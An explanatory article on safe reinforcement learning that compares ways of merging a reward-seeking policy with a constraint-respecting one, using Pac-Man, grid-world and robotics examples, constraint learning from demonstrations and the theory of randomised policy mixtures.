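# Combining a constraint-satisfying policy with a reward-maximising policy in one agent

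## The two policies and the problem of combining them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical reward. The reward measures success at a task, such as points scored in a game, parcels delivered or electricity saved. It usually leaves out some of what people want from the agent, such as avoiding certain shortcuts. One remedy is to give the agent two policies, or rules for choosing actions. One policy learns to earn reward, the other learns to respect constraints, and a further component turns their outputs into the single action the agent takes. The design of that component largely determines how often the agent breaks a constraint and how much reward it gives up.

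Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, studied a small case of this problem in the arcade game Pac-Man. The character earns 10 points for every dot it eats and 500 for clearing the maze, but loses 500 if a ghost catches it and 1 for every step. Eating one of two capsules makes the ghosts slow and harmless for 40 frames, during which the character can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers chose to treat eating ghosts as undesirable. Eating ghosts raises the maximum score in their maze from 1,370 points to 2,170, so an agent trained on the score alone will learn to do it.

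### States, rewards and costs

The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In Pac-Man the state covers the positions of the character and the ghosts, the remaining dots, and the time for which the ghosts stay edible. The actions are the moves. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and one game from start to finish is an episode. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from time t onwards:

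Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite in a task without an end. It also puts more weight on rewards that come sooner, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. With γ = 0.99, the 200 points for a ghost 15 steps away count as about 172.

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. The same action can have very different Q-values under different policies. For example, moving onto a capsule, which breaks no rule, has a high Q-value under a policy that hunts ghosts, because the agent can soon collect several rewards of 200. The same move is worth little under a policy that leaves ghosts alone.

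Costs work in the same way. Let c = 1 on any step on which the character eats a ghost and c = 0 otherwise. The Q-value for cost is then the expected (discounted) number of ghosts eaten from here on. A constrained Markov decision process adds such a cost to the ordinary model, together with a budget d, and sets the problem

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over the chance events in the game and in the policy.

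### Hard and soft constraints

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hard constraints from soft ones by the size of the budget d. If d equals the lowest cost that any episode can have, usually zero, the constraint is hard and the agent must never violate it. If d is larger, the constraint is soft, and some episodes may exceed d as long as the average cost does not.

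A budget on the average still allows large violations in individual games. Leaving discounting aside, a budget of half a ghost per game permits a policy that eats four ghosts in every eighth game and none in the other seven. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) criticises average budgets for this reason, and Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) write in *RECREG* that they are often inappropriate in highly safety-critical work. The constraint can be written more strictly. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common formulations, including a cap on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state and a limit that must hold with probability one at every step.

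A designer can also drop the budget and penalise each violation, so that the agent maximises E[Σ γᵗ (rₜ − w cₜ)] for some penalty weight w. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two versions for a heat pump. In the hard version, the controller minimises electricity use while keeping the room temperature always within its comfort bounds. In the soft version, it minimises electricity use plus w times the violation of those bounds. The two approaches are closely related, since the Lagrangian method adjusts w automatically until a single policy meets its budget.

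A penalty does not generally amount to a prohibition, though. If an action gains g points and leads to a violation with probability p, the penalty w deters the agent only if it is greater than g/p. When the action gains 200 points and is certain to cause a violation, any penalty above 200 is enough. When the action gains 50 points and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a violation, the penalty has to exceed 50,000. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, makes a similar argument about rare, profitable violations and adds that ever larger penalties degrade the numerical conditioning of the reward signal. Some finite penalty is large enough for any fixed risk, but no single penalty is large enough for every risk, and the designer seldom knows p.

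The choice between hard and soft constraints depends on the consequences of a violation. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a collision in autonomous driving, and notes that they require accurate models and produce conservative behaviour. It considers soft constraints appropriate for preferences, recoverable errors and exploration in simulation. It recommends using both, with soft penalties during training and a hard filter on actions at execution. Leaving ghosts alone is clearly a preference. The choice is less obvious for the toppled objects, excessive contact forces and collisions studied in the robotics work that supplies much of the evidence on two-policy agents.

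### The arbiter, and two kinds of constraint policy

The reward policy, π_R, results from training on the environment's reward and nothing else; some papers call it the task policy or the nominal policy. The constraint policy, π_C, results from training to respect the constraints. The arbiter is the function F that turns their outputs into one action:

aₜ = F(sₜ, π_R(·|sₜ), π_C(·|sₜ)).

This component has many names. Noothigattu and colleagues call theirs an orchestrator, *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has an "action decider", and Goodall and Belardinelli use the older term "shielding" for replacing a dangerous action with a safe one. Some arbiters need inputs that are not in the formula, such as an estimate of risk or a record of which policy they selected when the game began.

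The executed policy, meaning the behaviour that results from π_R, π_C and F together, can differ from both π_R and π_C. If π_R moves the character towards an edible ghost and π_C moves it away, an arbiter that alternates between them can leave the character moving back and forth, losing 1 point per step. Also, if the reward policy was trained alone, its Q-values are calculated as if it will always choose the actions. It will therefore make a detour to a capsule for the points from eating ghosts afterwards, even though the arbiter will stop it from eating them. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the other policy and the decider as part of the task policy's environment, because they change its dynamics. Some designs therefore train the reward policy with the safety component already in place. *FAITH* (2026) does this so that the policy can adapt to the interventions.

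The term "constraint policy" covers two different things, and papers often fail to distinguish them. The π_C of Noothigattu and colleagues plays the game. It comes from a learned reward function that still rewards eating dots and winning but heavily penalises eating ghosts. Over 100 games, it averaged 1,268.52 points and 0.03 ghosts eaten.

A recovery policy does not pursue the task. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained theirs only to lower the predicted probability of a future violation. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) used a robot arm that learns to insert a USB plug. They trained its recovery policy on recordings of people steering the arm from near-failure back to low-risk positions. The reward was minus the predicted risk, with no term for inserting the plug. A recovery policy for Pac-Man would earn nothing for eating dots. It could avoid the capsules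 for ever, losing a point a step. It would do equally well by its own measure if it ran into a dangerous ghost, because no violations can happen after the game ends.

This difference determines what an arbiter can do. If the constraint policy can only recover, the arbiter must eventually return control to π_R or the task stops. If the constraint policy can also perform the task, the arbiter can leave it in charge indefinitely, and always running π_C becomes a serious alternative to any more sophisticated scheme. A good result with one type of constraint policy is therefore weak evidence about the other.

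### Three places to merge two aims

A designer does not have to keep two policies until the end. In the setting of Noothigattu and colleagues, the agent observes the game score directly but learns the constraint only from demonstrations, which are recorded games in which the player avoids eating ghosts. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, turns these recordings into a reward for obeying the constraint. The researchers distinguish three stages of this process where a designer could combine the two aims.

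- At the data stage, the designer trains π_R on the score and uses it to generate many high-scoring games. These go into one pool with the constrained demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning on the pool yields one reward function, and ordinary reinforcement learning on that reward yields one policy.
- At the reward stage, the designer infers the constraint reward from the demonstrations, adds it to the environment's reward, and trains one policy on the sum.
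- At the policy stage, the designer trains a separate policy on each reward and leaves the merging to an arbiter.

A trade-off weight λ, which the user sets to control how much the constraint side counts against reward, can enter at any of the three points. Merging early is common in work on language models. *SafeSearch* (2025), for example, shuffles useful-answer and safety examples into one training set for a search agent and scores each example with the reward for its type.

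Noothigattu and colleagues chose the policy stage for interpretability. An observer can see at every moment which policy is choosing the action and, if the arbiter is simple enough, why. This gain is real but limited. The log records that π_C made a given move but not why π_C selected it, and the researchers concede that the policies themselves may be opaque. The gain also depends on the arbiter selecting one policy outright, because an average of two actions can't be attributed to either policy.

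They tested only the policy stage, so their paper offers no evidence that it gives better behaviour than the other two. One of their results slightly favours the reward stage. To produce the demonstrations, they trained a single policy on the game score with an extra penalty of 1,000 points per ghost, and that policy played well while mostly leaving ghosts alone. A designer who can write the constraint down may need only a penalty like this. They used this policy only to generate data, and they note that the exact constraint would not be available in real domains.

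Work on robots and control offers a different reason for separation, based on training. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that exploring to learn a task conflicts with limiting exploration to stay safe, and that a single policy trained to do both can end up worse at the task. With two policies, each can use a standard learning algorithm unchanged. *Guardian* (2025) makes the same point about gradients, the directions in which training adjusts a policy. The gradients for reward and for constraint satisfaction can conflict and destabilise learning. *FAITH* makes a similar argument. This reasoning seems sound as far as it goes, but separation moves the conflict to the arbiter, which still has to resolve it when π_R and π_C select different actions in a state. The arbiter may have less information for doing so than a single policy would have gathered over a long training run.

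### Why not run the constraint policy all the time?

Noothigattu and colleagues give four reasons not to use π_C for every move, even if it is the safer of the two policies and can play the game. Demonstrators may be good at showing what not to do but poor at showing how to score. The agent may find combinations of the two policies that no demonstrator thought of, and so obey the constraint while scoring higher than any demonstration. Some parts of the environment may lack demonstrations because they are dangerous, hard to model, or too dull to be worth an expert's time. Finally, an arbiter makes it visible which policy is acting.

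Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Poor demonstrations are a common problem, and a policy that imitates a mediocre player will be mediocre too. But in the Pac-Man maze, an arbiter that obeys the constraint can add at most about 100 points, because π_C already averages 1,268.52 and the maximum without eating ghosts is 1,370. A task with worse demonstrations would leave more room for improvement.

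Where demonstrations are missing, π_R can safely fill the gap if that part of the environment poses little danger. In a dangerous part, however, the missing demonstrations mean that the agent has learned no constraint, and giving control to a policy that optimises only reward is exactly what the designer wanted to avoid. Visibility is hardly a reason to prefer a combined agent to one that always runs π_C, since the latter leaves no doubt about which policy is acting. The researchers' later paper, *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019), restates the case with only the other three reasons.

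### The main arbitration rules

Arbiters differ in how often they decide and in whether they select one policy or combine the two.

- In per-episode selection, the arbiter picks one policy at the start of an episode and that policy acts until the end.
- In learned selection, a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from experience which of a few options pays best in which circumstances, picks a policy at every step.
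- In risk-triggered switching, π_R acts until a safety critic, a learned estimate of the probability that an action leads to a future violation, exceeds a threshold, and a recovery policy then takes over; under further assumptions some versions come with a proven bound on violations.
- In mixing, the arbiter combines the two policies' probabilities or Q-values for each available action and chooses from the combined scores.
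- In blending, which needs numerical actions such as steering angles, the agent executes the average b(s)·a_C + (1 − b(s))·a_R of the two policies' actions, and in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) the blending weight b(s) rises towards 1 as the system nears the edge of its safe region.

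## How an agent learns constraints it was never told

The demonstrations used to learn a constraint policy are unlabelled. A recorded game of Pac-Man, for example, doesn't mark the ghosts as forbidden, so inverse reinforcement learning has to find rewards or prohibitions that would explain the player's moves.

### Matching feature counts

Linear inverse reinforcement learning describes each step by a list of numbers called features, φ(s, a), and assumes that the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s, a) = w·φ(s, a). In Pac-Man the features might be dots eaten, ghosts eaten and time steps. The demonstrator's expected return is then

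E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ, aₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)].

The expectation on the right is the feature count, the discounted amount of each feature that the demonstrator collects per episode. Two policies with equal feature counts earn equal returns whatever w is. A learner that matches the demonstrator's counts therefore earns the same return under the demonstrator's reward, even if it never finds the true weights.

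The algorithm searches for w by adjusting it repeatedly. Suppose nobody eats a ghost in the demonstrations, but the best policy under the current weights eats two per game. The algorithm lowers the weight on ghosts, then solves the game and compares the counts again.

Matching alone does not settle the weights. As Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, point out, a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because every policy is then optimal. Multiplying all the weights by ten also leaves the best policy unchanged, so their size is arbitrary. The usual remedy is the maximum-entropy method, which Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008. Among all the probability distributions over trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions) that match the counts, it picks the most random one. In a world without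 chance events this gives

P(τ | w) = exp(w·φ(τ)) / Z(w),

where φ(τ) adds up the features along trajectory τ and Z(w) makes the probabilities sum to one. A trajectory worth one point more is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely, so the model allows for mistakes but expects expensive ones to be rare. The algorithm chooses the w that makes the demonstrations most probable. The gradient for doing so is the demonstrators' feature counts minus the counts expected under the current w.

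### Learning only the penalty

Often the designer already knows the reward for the task, and only the constraint is missing. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, keep this nominal reward R_N fixed and learn a residual penalty R_P:

R_C = R_N − R_P, and therefore w_C = w_N − w_P.

Since w_N does not change, raising w_P by some amount lowers w_C by the same amount, and the maximum-entropy gradient changes sign:

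gradient for w_P = (feature counts expected under R_C) − (demonstrators' feature counts).

The penalty on a feature rises while the current policy encounters that feature more often than the demonstrators did, and stops changing when the two counts are equal.

This also explains why the penalties come out on the scale of the reward. Take two routes to the same goal, where route A crosses a suspect cell and route B goes round it. If only A carries a penalty, the maximum-entropy formula gives

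log[P(A)/P(B)] = R_N(A) − R_N(B) − R_P(A),

which rearranges to

R_P(A) = R_N(A) − R_N(B) − log[P(A)/P(B)].

Suppose A is worth 8 points more than B, but the demonstrators take A only once for every 20 times they take B. The logarithm of 1/20 is about −3, so they act as if A were worth about 3 points less than B, which implies a penalty of about 11 points on A. Because the penalty offsets a known difference in nominal reward, it is measured in the same points. Arbiters that compare or average the two policies' Q-values need this common scale.

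The scale depends on the assumption that one point multiplies the odds by e. If the real demonstrators are more careful than that, the method overestimates the penalty. If they never take route A, as with an absolute prohibition, the likelihood keeps rising as the penalty grows, so there is no finite best estimate and the final number depends on when training stops.

Glazier and colleagues also convert each penalty into a probability that the transition is forbidden:

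ζ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_P − σ)/σ)), with σ = √((σ_N² + σ_C²)/2).

Here σ_N and σ_C are the standard deviations of the rewards in the nominal world and in the learned constrained world. A penalty of σ gives a probability of 0.5, and 3σ gives 0.88. A penalty of zero still gives 0.27, so ζ works better as a score for ranking transitions than as a literal probability. The formula also applies to a subset of features, such as the colours of cells, so a designer can apply a rule like "avoid blue cells" to a different map.

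### The grid-world tests

Glazier and colleagues tested the method on grids of 9 by 9 cells. The agent lost 4 points for each move (about 5.7 for a diagonal one) and 50 for breaking a constraint, and it gained 10 for reaching the goal. The feature list had 92 entries, one for each of the 81 cells, eight actions and three colours.

They first compared their method with that of Scobee and Sastry (2020), who introduced maximum-likelihood constraint inference, using hard constraints on a single grid without chance events. They drew 10 independent sets of 100 demonstrations and counted a constraint as found when ζ was at least 0.6. Their method produced fewer false positives (constraints that do not exist) than Scobee and Sastry's when there were few demonstrations, and about as many when there were more.

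The main test used soft constraints on random grids, with a 10% chance that a random action would replace the chosen one. Each grid had six blue cells, six green cells and six constrained cells, and the start was at least eight moves from the goal. The researchers again used 10 sets of 100 demonstrations. A false positive was now a permitted transition whose estimated ζ exceeded its true ζ by more than a tolerance χ, and a false negative was a constrained transition whose estimated ζ fell below its true ζ by more than χ. Both error counts fell steeply as the number of demonstrations grew. At χ = 0.2, the method almost never found a constraint where none existed and rarely underestimated a real one, even with fairly few demonstrations. But χ is used only for scoring, so raising it lowers both error counts without changing what the method learned.

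These were favourable conditions. The feature list included every cell, action and colour that could carry a constraint. The researchers generated the demonstrations themselves and left experiments with human decision makers for later. The penalty for a violation was also very large compared with the 4 points lost on each move. An optimal traveller would accept 12 extra moves to avoid one violation, far more than it takes to walk round a few cells. The constraints were therefore nearly hard in practice, although the mathematics treated them as soft. As a result, the tests reveal little about constraints that people sometimes choose to break, such as a speed limit in an emergency, which was the paper's motivating case.

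### How errors reach the arbiter

Glazier and colleagues first learn the penalties, then compute one policy from the nominal reward and another from the constrained reward. Most arbiters receive only the outputs of these two policies, and the two kinds of error affect them very differently.

A false positive makes π_C avoid something harmless, and the agent loses reward whenever the arbiter follows π_C instead of π_R. A false negative is worse because π_C and π_R may then choose the same forbidden action, and selecting, mixing or blending identical choices doesn't change the action. Only a component with its own information, such as a safety critic trained on recorded violations, could prevent the violation.

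Many different constraints can explain the same behaviour. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a single demonstrated path that three different forbidden regions explain equally well. The standard remedy is to prefer the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour. Scobee and Sastry added forbidden states one at a time, choosing those that best explained why the demonstrators had passed up high rewards. Malik and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to continuous states with a neural network and a term that discourages unnecessary constraints. This preference is sensible, but it misses any real constraint that the demonstrators had no reason to break during their task. If π_R later pursues a different task, π_C may not prevent it from breaking that constraint.

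The same problem arises in choosing between a penalty and a prohibition. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the shortest path earns 10 points but crosses a cell that the demonstrators avoid by taking a path worth 9. Either a penalty of 1.5 on the cell or a ban would explain their choice. In an environment where the detour earns only 8, an agent that learned the penalty takes the shortest path, for a net 8.5, while an agent that learned the ban still takes the detour. If π_C learned the penalty, an arbiter that defers to it would therefore violate the constraint, even though π_C reproduced the demonstrations perfectly.

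An agent cannot learn a constraint accurately if its features omit something the constraint depends on. Liu and colleagues note that the safe distance between merging cars depends on speed, traffic and weather. If the features omit the weather, the algorithm can only learn a compromise distance, so π_C permits dangerous merging on wet roads and intervenes unnecessarily on dry ones. More demonstrations do not help, because the algorithm cannot represent the difference between wet and dry roads.

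An algorithm that learns constraints from demonstrations can mistake states that demonstrators never visit for forbidden ones. Shah and colleagues show this in a grid where all travellers must avoid water, but some prefer grass and others prefer rocks. From 20 unlabelled trajectories, their algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary cells that nobody had crossed. A threshold controls how much a new constraint must improve the explanation before the algorithm accepts it. If the threshold is too high, the algorithm misses real constraints, and if it is too low, the algorithm forbids cells that travellers merely disliked. Over 50 repetitions at one setting, about 13% of the cells marked as forbidden were actually permitted, and the algorithm missed about 4.5% of the real constraints.

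The residual-penalty method can err in the opposite direction. If neither the demonstrators nor the current policy visits a cell, both feature counts are close to zero and the penalty barely changes from its starting value. If that value is zero, π_C treats the cell as harmless. This matters little when π_C always acts, because it rarely visits such cells. But an arbiter that lets π_R act part of the time can bring the agent to them and then rely on π_C, which has learned nothing about them.

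**Demonstrators make mistakes.** The algorithm of Shah and colleagues considers only unvisited states as possible constraints, so after a single slip into the water it could never identify that cell as a constraint. With the residual-penalty method, one slip among 100 demonstrations only lowers the estimated penalty. Neither approach can easily separate what people avoid from what they cannot do. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers competent operators limited by their controls, a blocked view or low precision. Inverse reinforcement learning builds those limits into the reward it infers. If a joystick moves a robot arm along only one axis at a time, the algorithm may learn to penalise diagonal movements, and the arbiter will then block efficient actions that no one meant to forbid.

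A constraint learned from demonstrations depends on what the demonstrator's machine can do. Someone driving through a forest avoids the trees, but also avoids any position and speed from which a crash is inevitable. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, proved that, under idealised conditions, constraint learning recovers this larger set of states rather than just the trees. They then learned constraints from about 200 demonstrations from each of two simulated cars, one able to steer and change speed about twice as strongly as the other. The learned forbidden region was larger for the less agile car, as the theory predicts.

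A constraint learned from one car is useful to an arbiter on the same car because the warning comes before it is too late to turn. It can be wrong for another car. For example, a constraint learned from a clumsy vehicle makes an agile one too cautious. Qadri and colleagues show that a clumsy vehicle can still learn a good policy from an agile vehicle's constraint if it plans with its own dynamics. An arbiter that only checks whether the next state is forbidden doesn't do this planning, so on the clumsy vehicle it would intervene too late to prevent a crash.

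### Constraint learning in 2025 and 2026

Most current methods belong to inverse constrained reinforcement learning. They assume a known reward and alternate between two steps, as described in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025). The learner first trains a policy to maximise reward under the current constraint, then updates the constraint to separate the states this policy visits from those the expert visits. Repeating these steps gradually rules out the high-reward shortcuts that the expert did not take.

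However, the learner usually has to try the shortcuts, and some are unsafe. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid this by testing the shortcuts in a learned model. They train the model to predict how the system moves, make small random changes to the expert's actions, and keep the changes that the model predicts would have earned more reward. If the expert was optimal, any such change must break a constraint, because otherwise the expert would have made it. The method uses these simulated trajectories as its examples of unsafe behaviour.

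In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also needs recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. On five simulated robot tasks, the new method cut violations by 35% to 97% relative to ICSDICE. For example, a four-legged robot with a blocked area spent about 15 of 1,000 steps in violation, compared with 82 under ICSDICE, and earned slightly more reward. That rate would still be unacceptable for a hard constraint. The method also depends heavily on good experts, because it may mark a better route as forbidden when the expert has only overlooked it.

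Other work tries to get more out of the demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) generates new demonstrations where they would be most informative about the constraint. Liu and colleagues' 2024 method lets the designer choose a confidence level, then returns a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one. An arbiter using such a constraint would have fewer false negatives but more false positives, which is usually better if violations are serious. The method also indicates when to stop collecting data. Shah and colleagues sort demonstrators with different aims into groups that share the same constraints. Their average squared error was 0.027, against 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods. However, a version of their algorithm with only one group found constraints almost as well, so the grouping probably explains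 little of the gain.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) combines expected reward and estimated safety in the same Q-values. This builds the trade-off into one policy, so there is no separate π_C for an arbiter to use.

### Writing the rule down instead

An agent may not need to infer a constraint that someone can state. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues wrote the rule against eating ghosts in a formal logic of obligations and applied it to a "vegan" Pac-Man. Before each move, a theorem prover (a program that draws conclusions from logical rules) removes every action that could lead to eating a ghost, and the reward policy chooses among the rest. If no action complies, the supervisor picks a "lesser evil" by comparing how many norms each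 action would obey and break, and it reports the violation. The reward policy alone averaged 1,503.5 points and 1.7 ghosts per game. With the supervisor, it averaged 1,211.67 points and ate no ghosts in 100 games. The learned π_C of Noothigattu and colleagues scored about 57 points more in the same maze but ate an occasional ghost. A written rule can still have gaps. In a "vegetarian" version that protected only the blue ghost, Pac-Man sometimes reached a capsule and the ghost at the same moment, when the rule did not yet apply because the ghost was still dangerous. Neufeld and colleagues found the problem in the violation reports and added a norm that keeps Pac-Man away from four risky spots when a ghost is near. This eliminated the remaining violations without retraining, but the average score fell from 1,413.8 to 1,336.2.

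## Picking one policy for a whole episode, and the trade-off this sets

Before each episode, the simplest arbiter picks π_R with probability p and π_C otherwise, and the chosen policy keeps control until the episode ends. Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, call this a mixed policy. The arbiter doesn't need to estimate risk or put the two policies' Q-values on a common scale. The policies also can't interfere with each other during an episode, so in Pac-Man the ghost-hunting policy can detour to a capsule and then hunt the ghosts.

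### A straight line between the two policies

Over many episodes, a share p of the results comes from π_R and the rest from π_C. The expected return J and the expected cost C are therefore weighted averages:

J(p) = p·J_R + (1 − p)·J_C

C(p) = p·C_R + (1 − p)·C_C.

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) point out in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* that the same is true of any expected value. This includes the probability of a violation, which is the expected value of a variable that equals 1 if the episode contains a violation and 0 otherwise. On a graph of return against cost, raising p from 0 to 1 moves the agent along a straight line from π_C to π_R.

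Suppose π_R returns 100 points and violates the constraint in 40% of episodes, π_C returns 60 points and violates it in 2%, and the budget is 10%. The coin has to satisfy

0.40p + 0.02(1 − p) = 0.10,

which gives p = 0.08/0.38 ≈ 0.21 and an expected return of 60 + 0.21 × 40 ≈ 68 points. Each extra percentage point of violations buys about 1.05 points of return, and this rate is the same everywhere on the line. The trade-off weight λ, which here is just 1 − p, selects a point on the line but can't improve the exchange rate.

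The calculation requires accurate violation rates for both policies. If π_R actually violates the constraint in 60% of episodes, an agent using the same coin violates it in about 14%, well over the budget.

An arbiter that chooses the policy based on the state can do much better than the coin. Suppose π_R earns half of its 40-point advantage in states without hazards. An arbiter that runs π_R in those states and π_C everywhere else returns 80 points and violates the constraint in 2% of episodes. The coin returns 80 points only at p = 0.5, where it violates the constraint in 21% of episodes. This assumes that the arbiter can identify the hazard-free states, and that running π_R there doesn't bring the agent into hazardous states more often or in a worse position. If so, the gain is large enough to justify a more complicated arbiter, such as a bandit that learns which policy to run at each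 step.

### The frontier

Each policy's violation rate and expected return give it a point on the graph. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) relies on the fact that, when policies may randomise, the achievable points form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. The frontier is the part of the polytope's edge where no policy can improve one quantity without worsening the other. According to *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), every point on the frontier can be reached by mixing deterministic policies, each of which always chooses the same action in a given state.

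Choosing at random between policies at the start of each episode can therefore be very useful, if they are the right policies. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example with two objectives, one of which is the success of a mission. A mixture that runs one policy in 65% of episodes and a strictly safe policy in the other 35% succeeds 90.25% of the time and averages −13.225 on the other objective. It does better than a third, deterministic policy on both objectives. The paper warns, however, that people may prefer the more consistent results of a deterministic policy to the mixture's widely varying behaviour.

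The line between π_R and π_C usually runs below the frontier. Adding two deterministic policies to the worked example shows how far below. Policy A is the state-dependent rule above. Policy B is the same, except that it also follows π_R at one hazardous crossing, which raises the return to 92 and the violation rate to 14%. The last three columns give the return minus a penalty for each violation, and the example assumes that no other policy scores higher.

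| Policy | Violation rate | Return | Score with penalty 50 | Score with penalty 100 | Score with penalty 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_R | 40% | 100 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| B | 14% | 92 | 85 | 78 | 64 |
| A | 2% | 80 | 79 | 78 | 76 |
| π_C | 2% | 60 | 59 | 58 | 56 |

If the penalty is somewhat below 100, the best policy is B, which exceeds the budget. Above 100, it is A, which leaves most of the budget unused. At exactly 100, A, B and any coin that chooses between them are equally good, so no penalty makes a violation rate of 10% the unique best choice. A coin that picks B in two episodes out of three violates the constraint in exactly 10% of all episodes and returns 88 points, compared with 68 for the coin between π_R and π_C.

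### Why an optimum needs at most two policies

The example illustrates a classical theorem from *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* (Beutler and Ross, 1985). The paper considers a controller that maximises long-run average reward in a system with finitely many states, while keeping one average cost within a budget. It proves that, under mild conditions, either a single deterministic policy or a mixture of two is optimal, even among policies that use the system's whole history.

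Their proof raises the penalty gradually from zero. The cost of the best policy never increases as the penalty grows. It either meets the budget exactly at some point, in which case one policy is enough, or jumps over the budget at a critical penalty w*. Two deterministic policies are optimal at w*, one with a cost above the budget d and one with a cost below it, and a suitable mixture of them has a cost of exactly d. Now take any other policy u that respects the budget. It can't have a higher penalised score than the mixture, so

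J(mixture) − w*·d ≥ J(u) − w*·C(u),

which rearranges to

J(mixture) ≥ J(u) + w*·(d − C(u)).

The last term is never negative, because u costs at most d. The mixture therefore returns at least as much as u.

If the reward policy already meets the budget, it is optimal and the agent needs no arbiter, as *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) notes. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) treats the general problem of one controller with several objectives and limits. Under the classical bound, an optimal mixture needs at most one more policy than there are constraints. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) tightens this bound by counting only independent, binding constraints, and it implements the optimum by choosing one policy at random at the start.

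Both policies in the theorem's optimal mixture maximise the same objective, reward minus w* times cost, so the theorem does not support tossing a coin between π_R and π_C. π_R maximises reward with no penalty, and at the critical penalty in the table it scores 18 points less than A or B. π_C maximises whatever reward its designer inferred from demonstrations. Under the method of Glazier and colleagues, π_C could be one of the two optimal policies if the learned penalty matched w*, but that penalty depends on how careful the demonstrators were, not on the budget. Even if the two matched, π_R would be the right policy to mix with π_C only if no policy between them offered a better compromise.

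The two optimal policies can be almost identical. In a note added to their paper, Beutler and Ross report that an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most one state. *Splitting Randomized Stationary Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, a talk abstract from Georgia Tech, describes a proof that, for discounted problems, each policy in an optimal mixture can differ from the next at just one state. In the example, A and B differ only at the crossing, so the best arbiter would choose at random there and follow a fixed rule everywhere else.

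Sometimes the agent doesn't need to flip a coin. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* shows that, with one constraint on a long-run average, a non-random round-robin schedule is also optimal. In the example, a comparable schedule would run B for two episodes and then A for one. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, consider environments where no individual starting state or next state has a positive probability, as can happen with continuous measurements. They prove that for every policy in such an environment, some deterministic policy has the same expected returns and costs, in effect using the fine detail of a measurement in place of a coin flip.

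### Learning the policies to mix

Le and colleagues turned this theory into a learning algorithm. It starts with a penalty for each constraint and trains the best policy for those penalties. It then estimates that policy's costs, raises the penalties for the constraints it breaks relative to the other penalties, and trains again. At the end, it returns a mixture that gives equal weight to the policy from each round. In the example above, the algorithm would eventually switch between A and B as the penalty moved back and forth across 100, with B making up about two thirds of the rounds.

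The first test of the algorithm used an 8 × 8 grid with holes in the ice and 5,000 recorded attempts by a deliberately imperfect policy. The limit on the discounted probability of falling into a hole was 0.1, about 75% of that policy's rate. The mixture stayed within the limit in testing and reached the goal about as well as an agent trained without the constraint. A harder test used images from a car-racing game and about 1,500 recorded drives, with limits on braking and on distance from the centre of the lane. The mixture exceeded the braking limit in its first few rounds, but then met both limits and drove about as well as an unconstrained agent.

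A conventional method with fixed penalties did not stay acceptably within the limits, even when Le and colleagues gave it the penalties their own algorithm had found. We would expect this from the table, because a small change near the critical penalty can switch the best policy from A to B. However, the conventional method also used a different learning algorithm, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of mixing.

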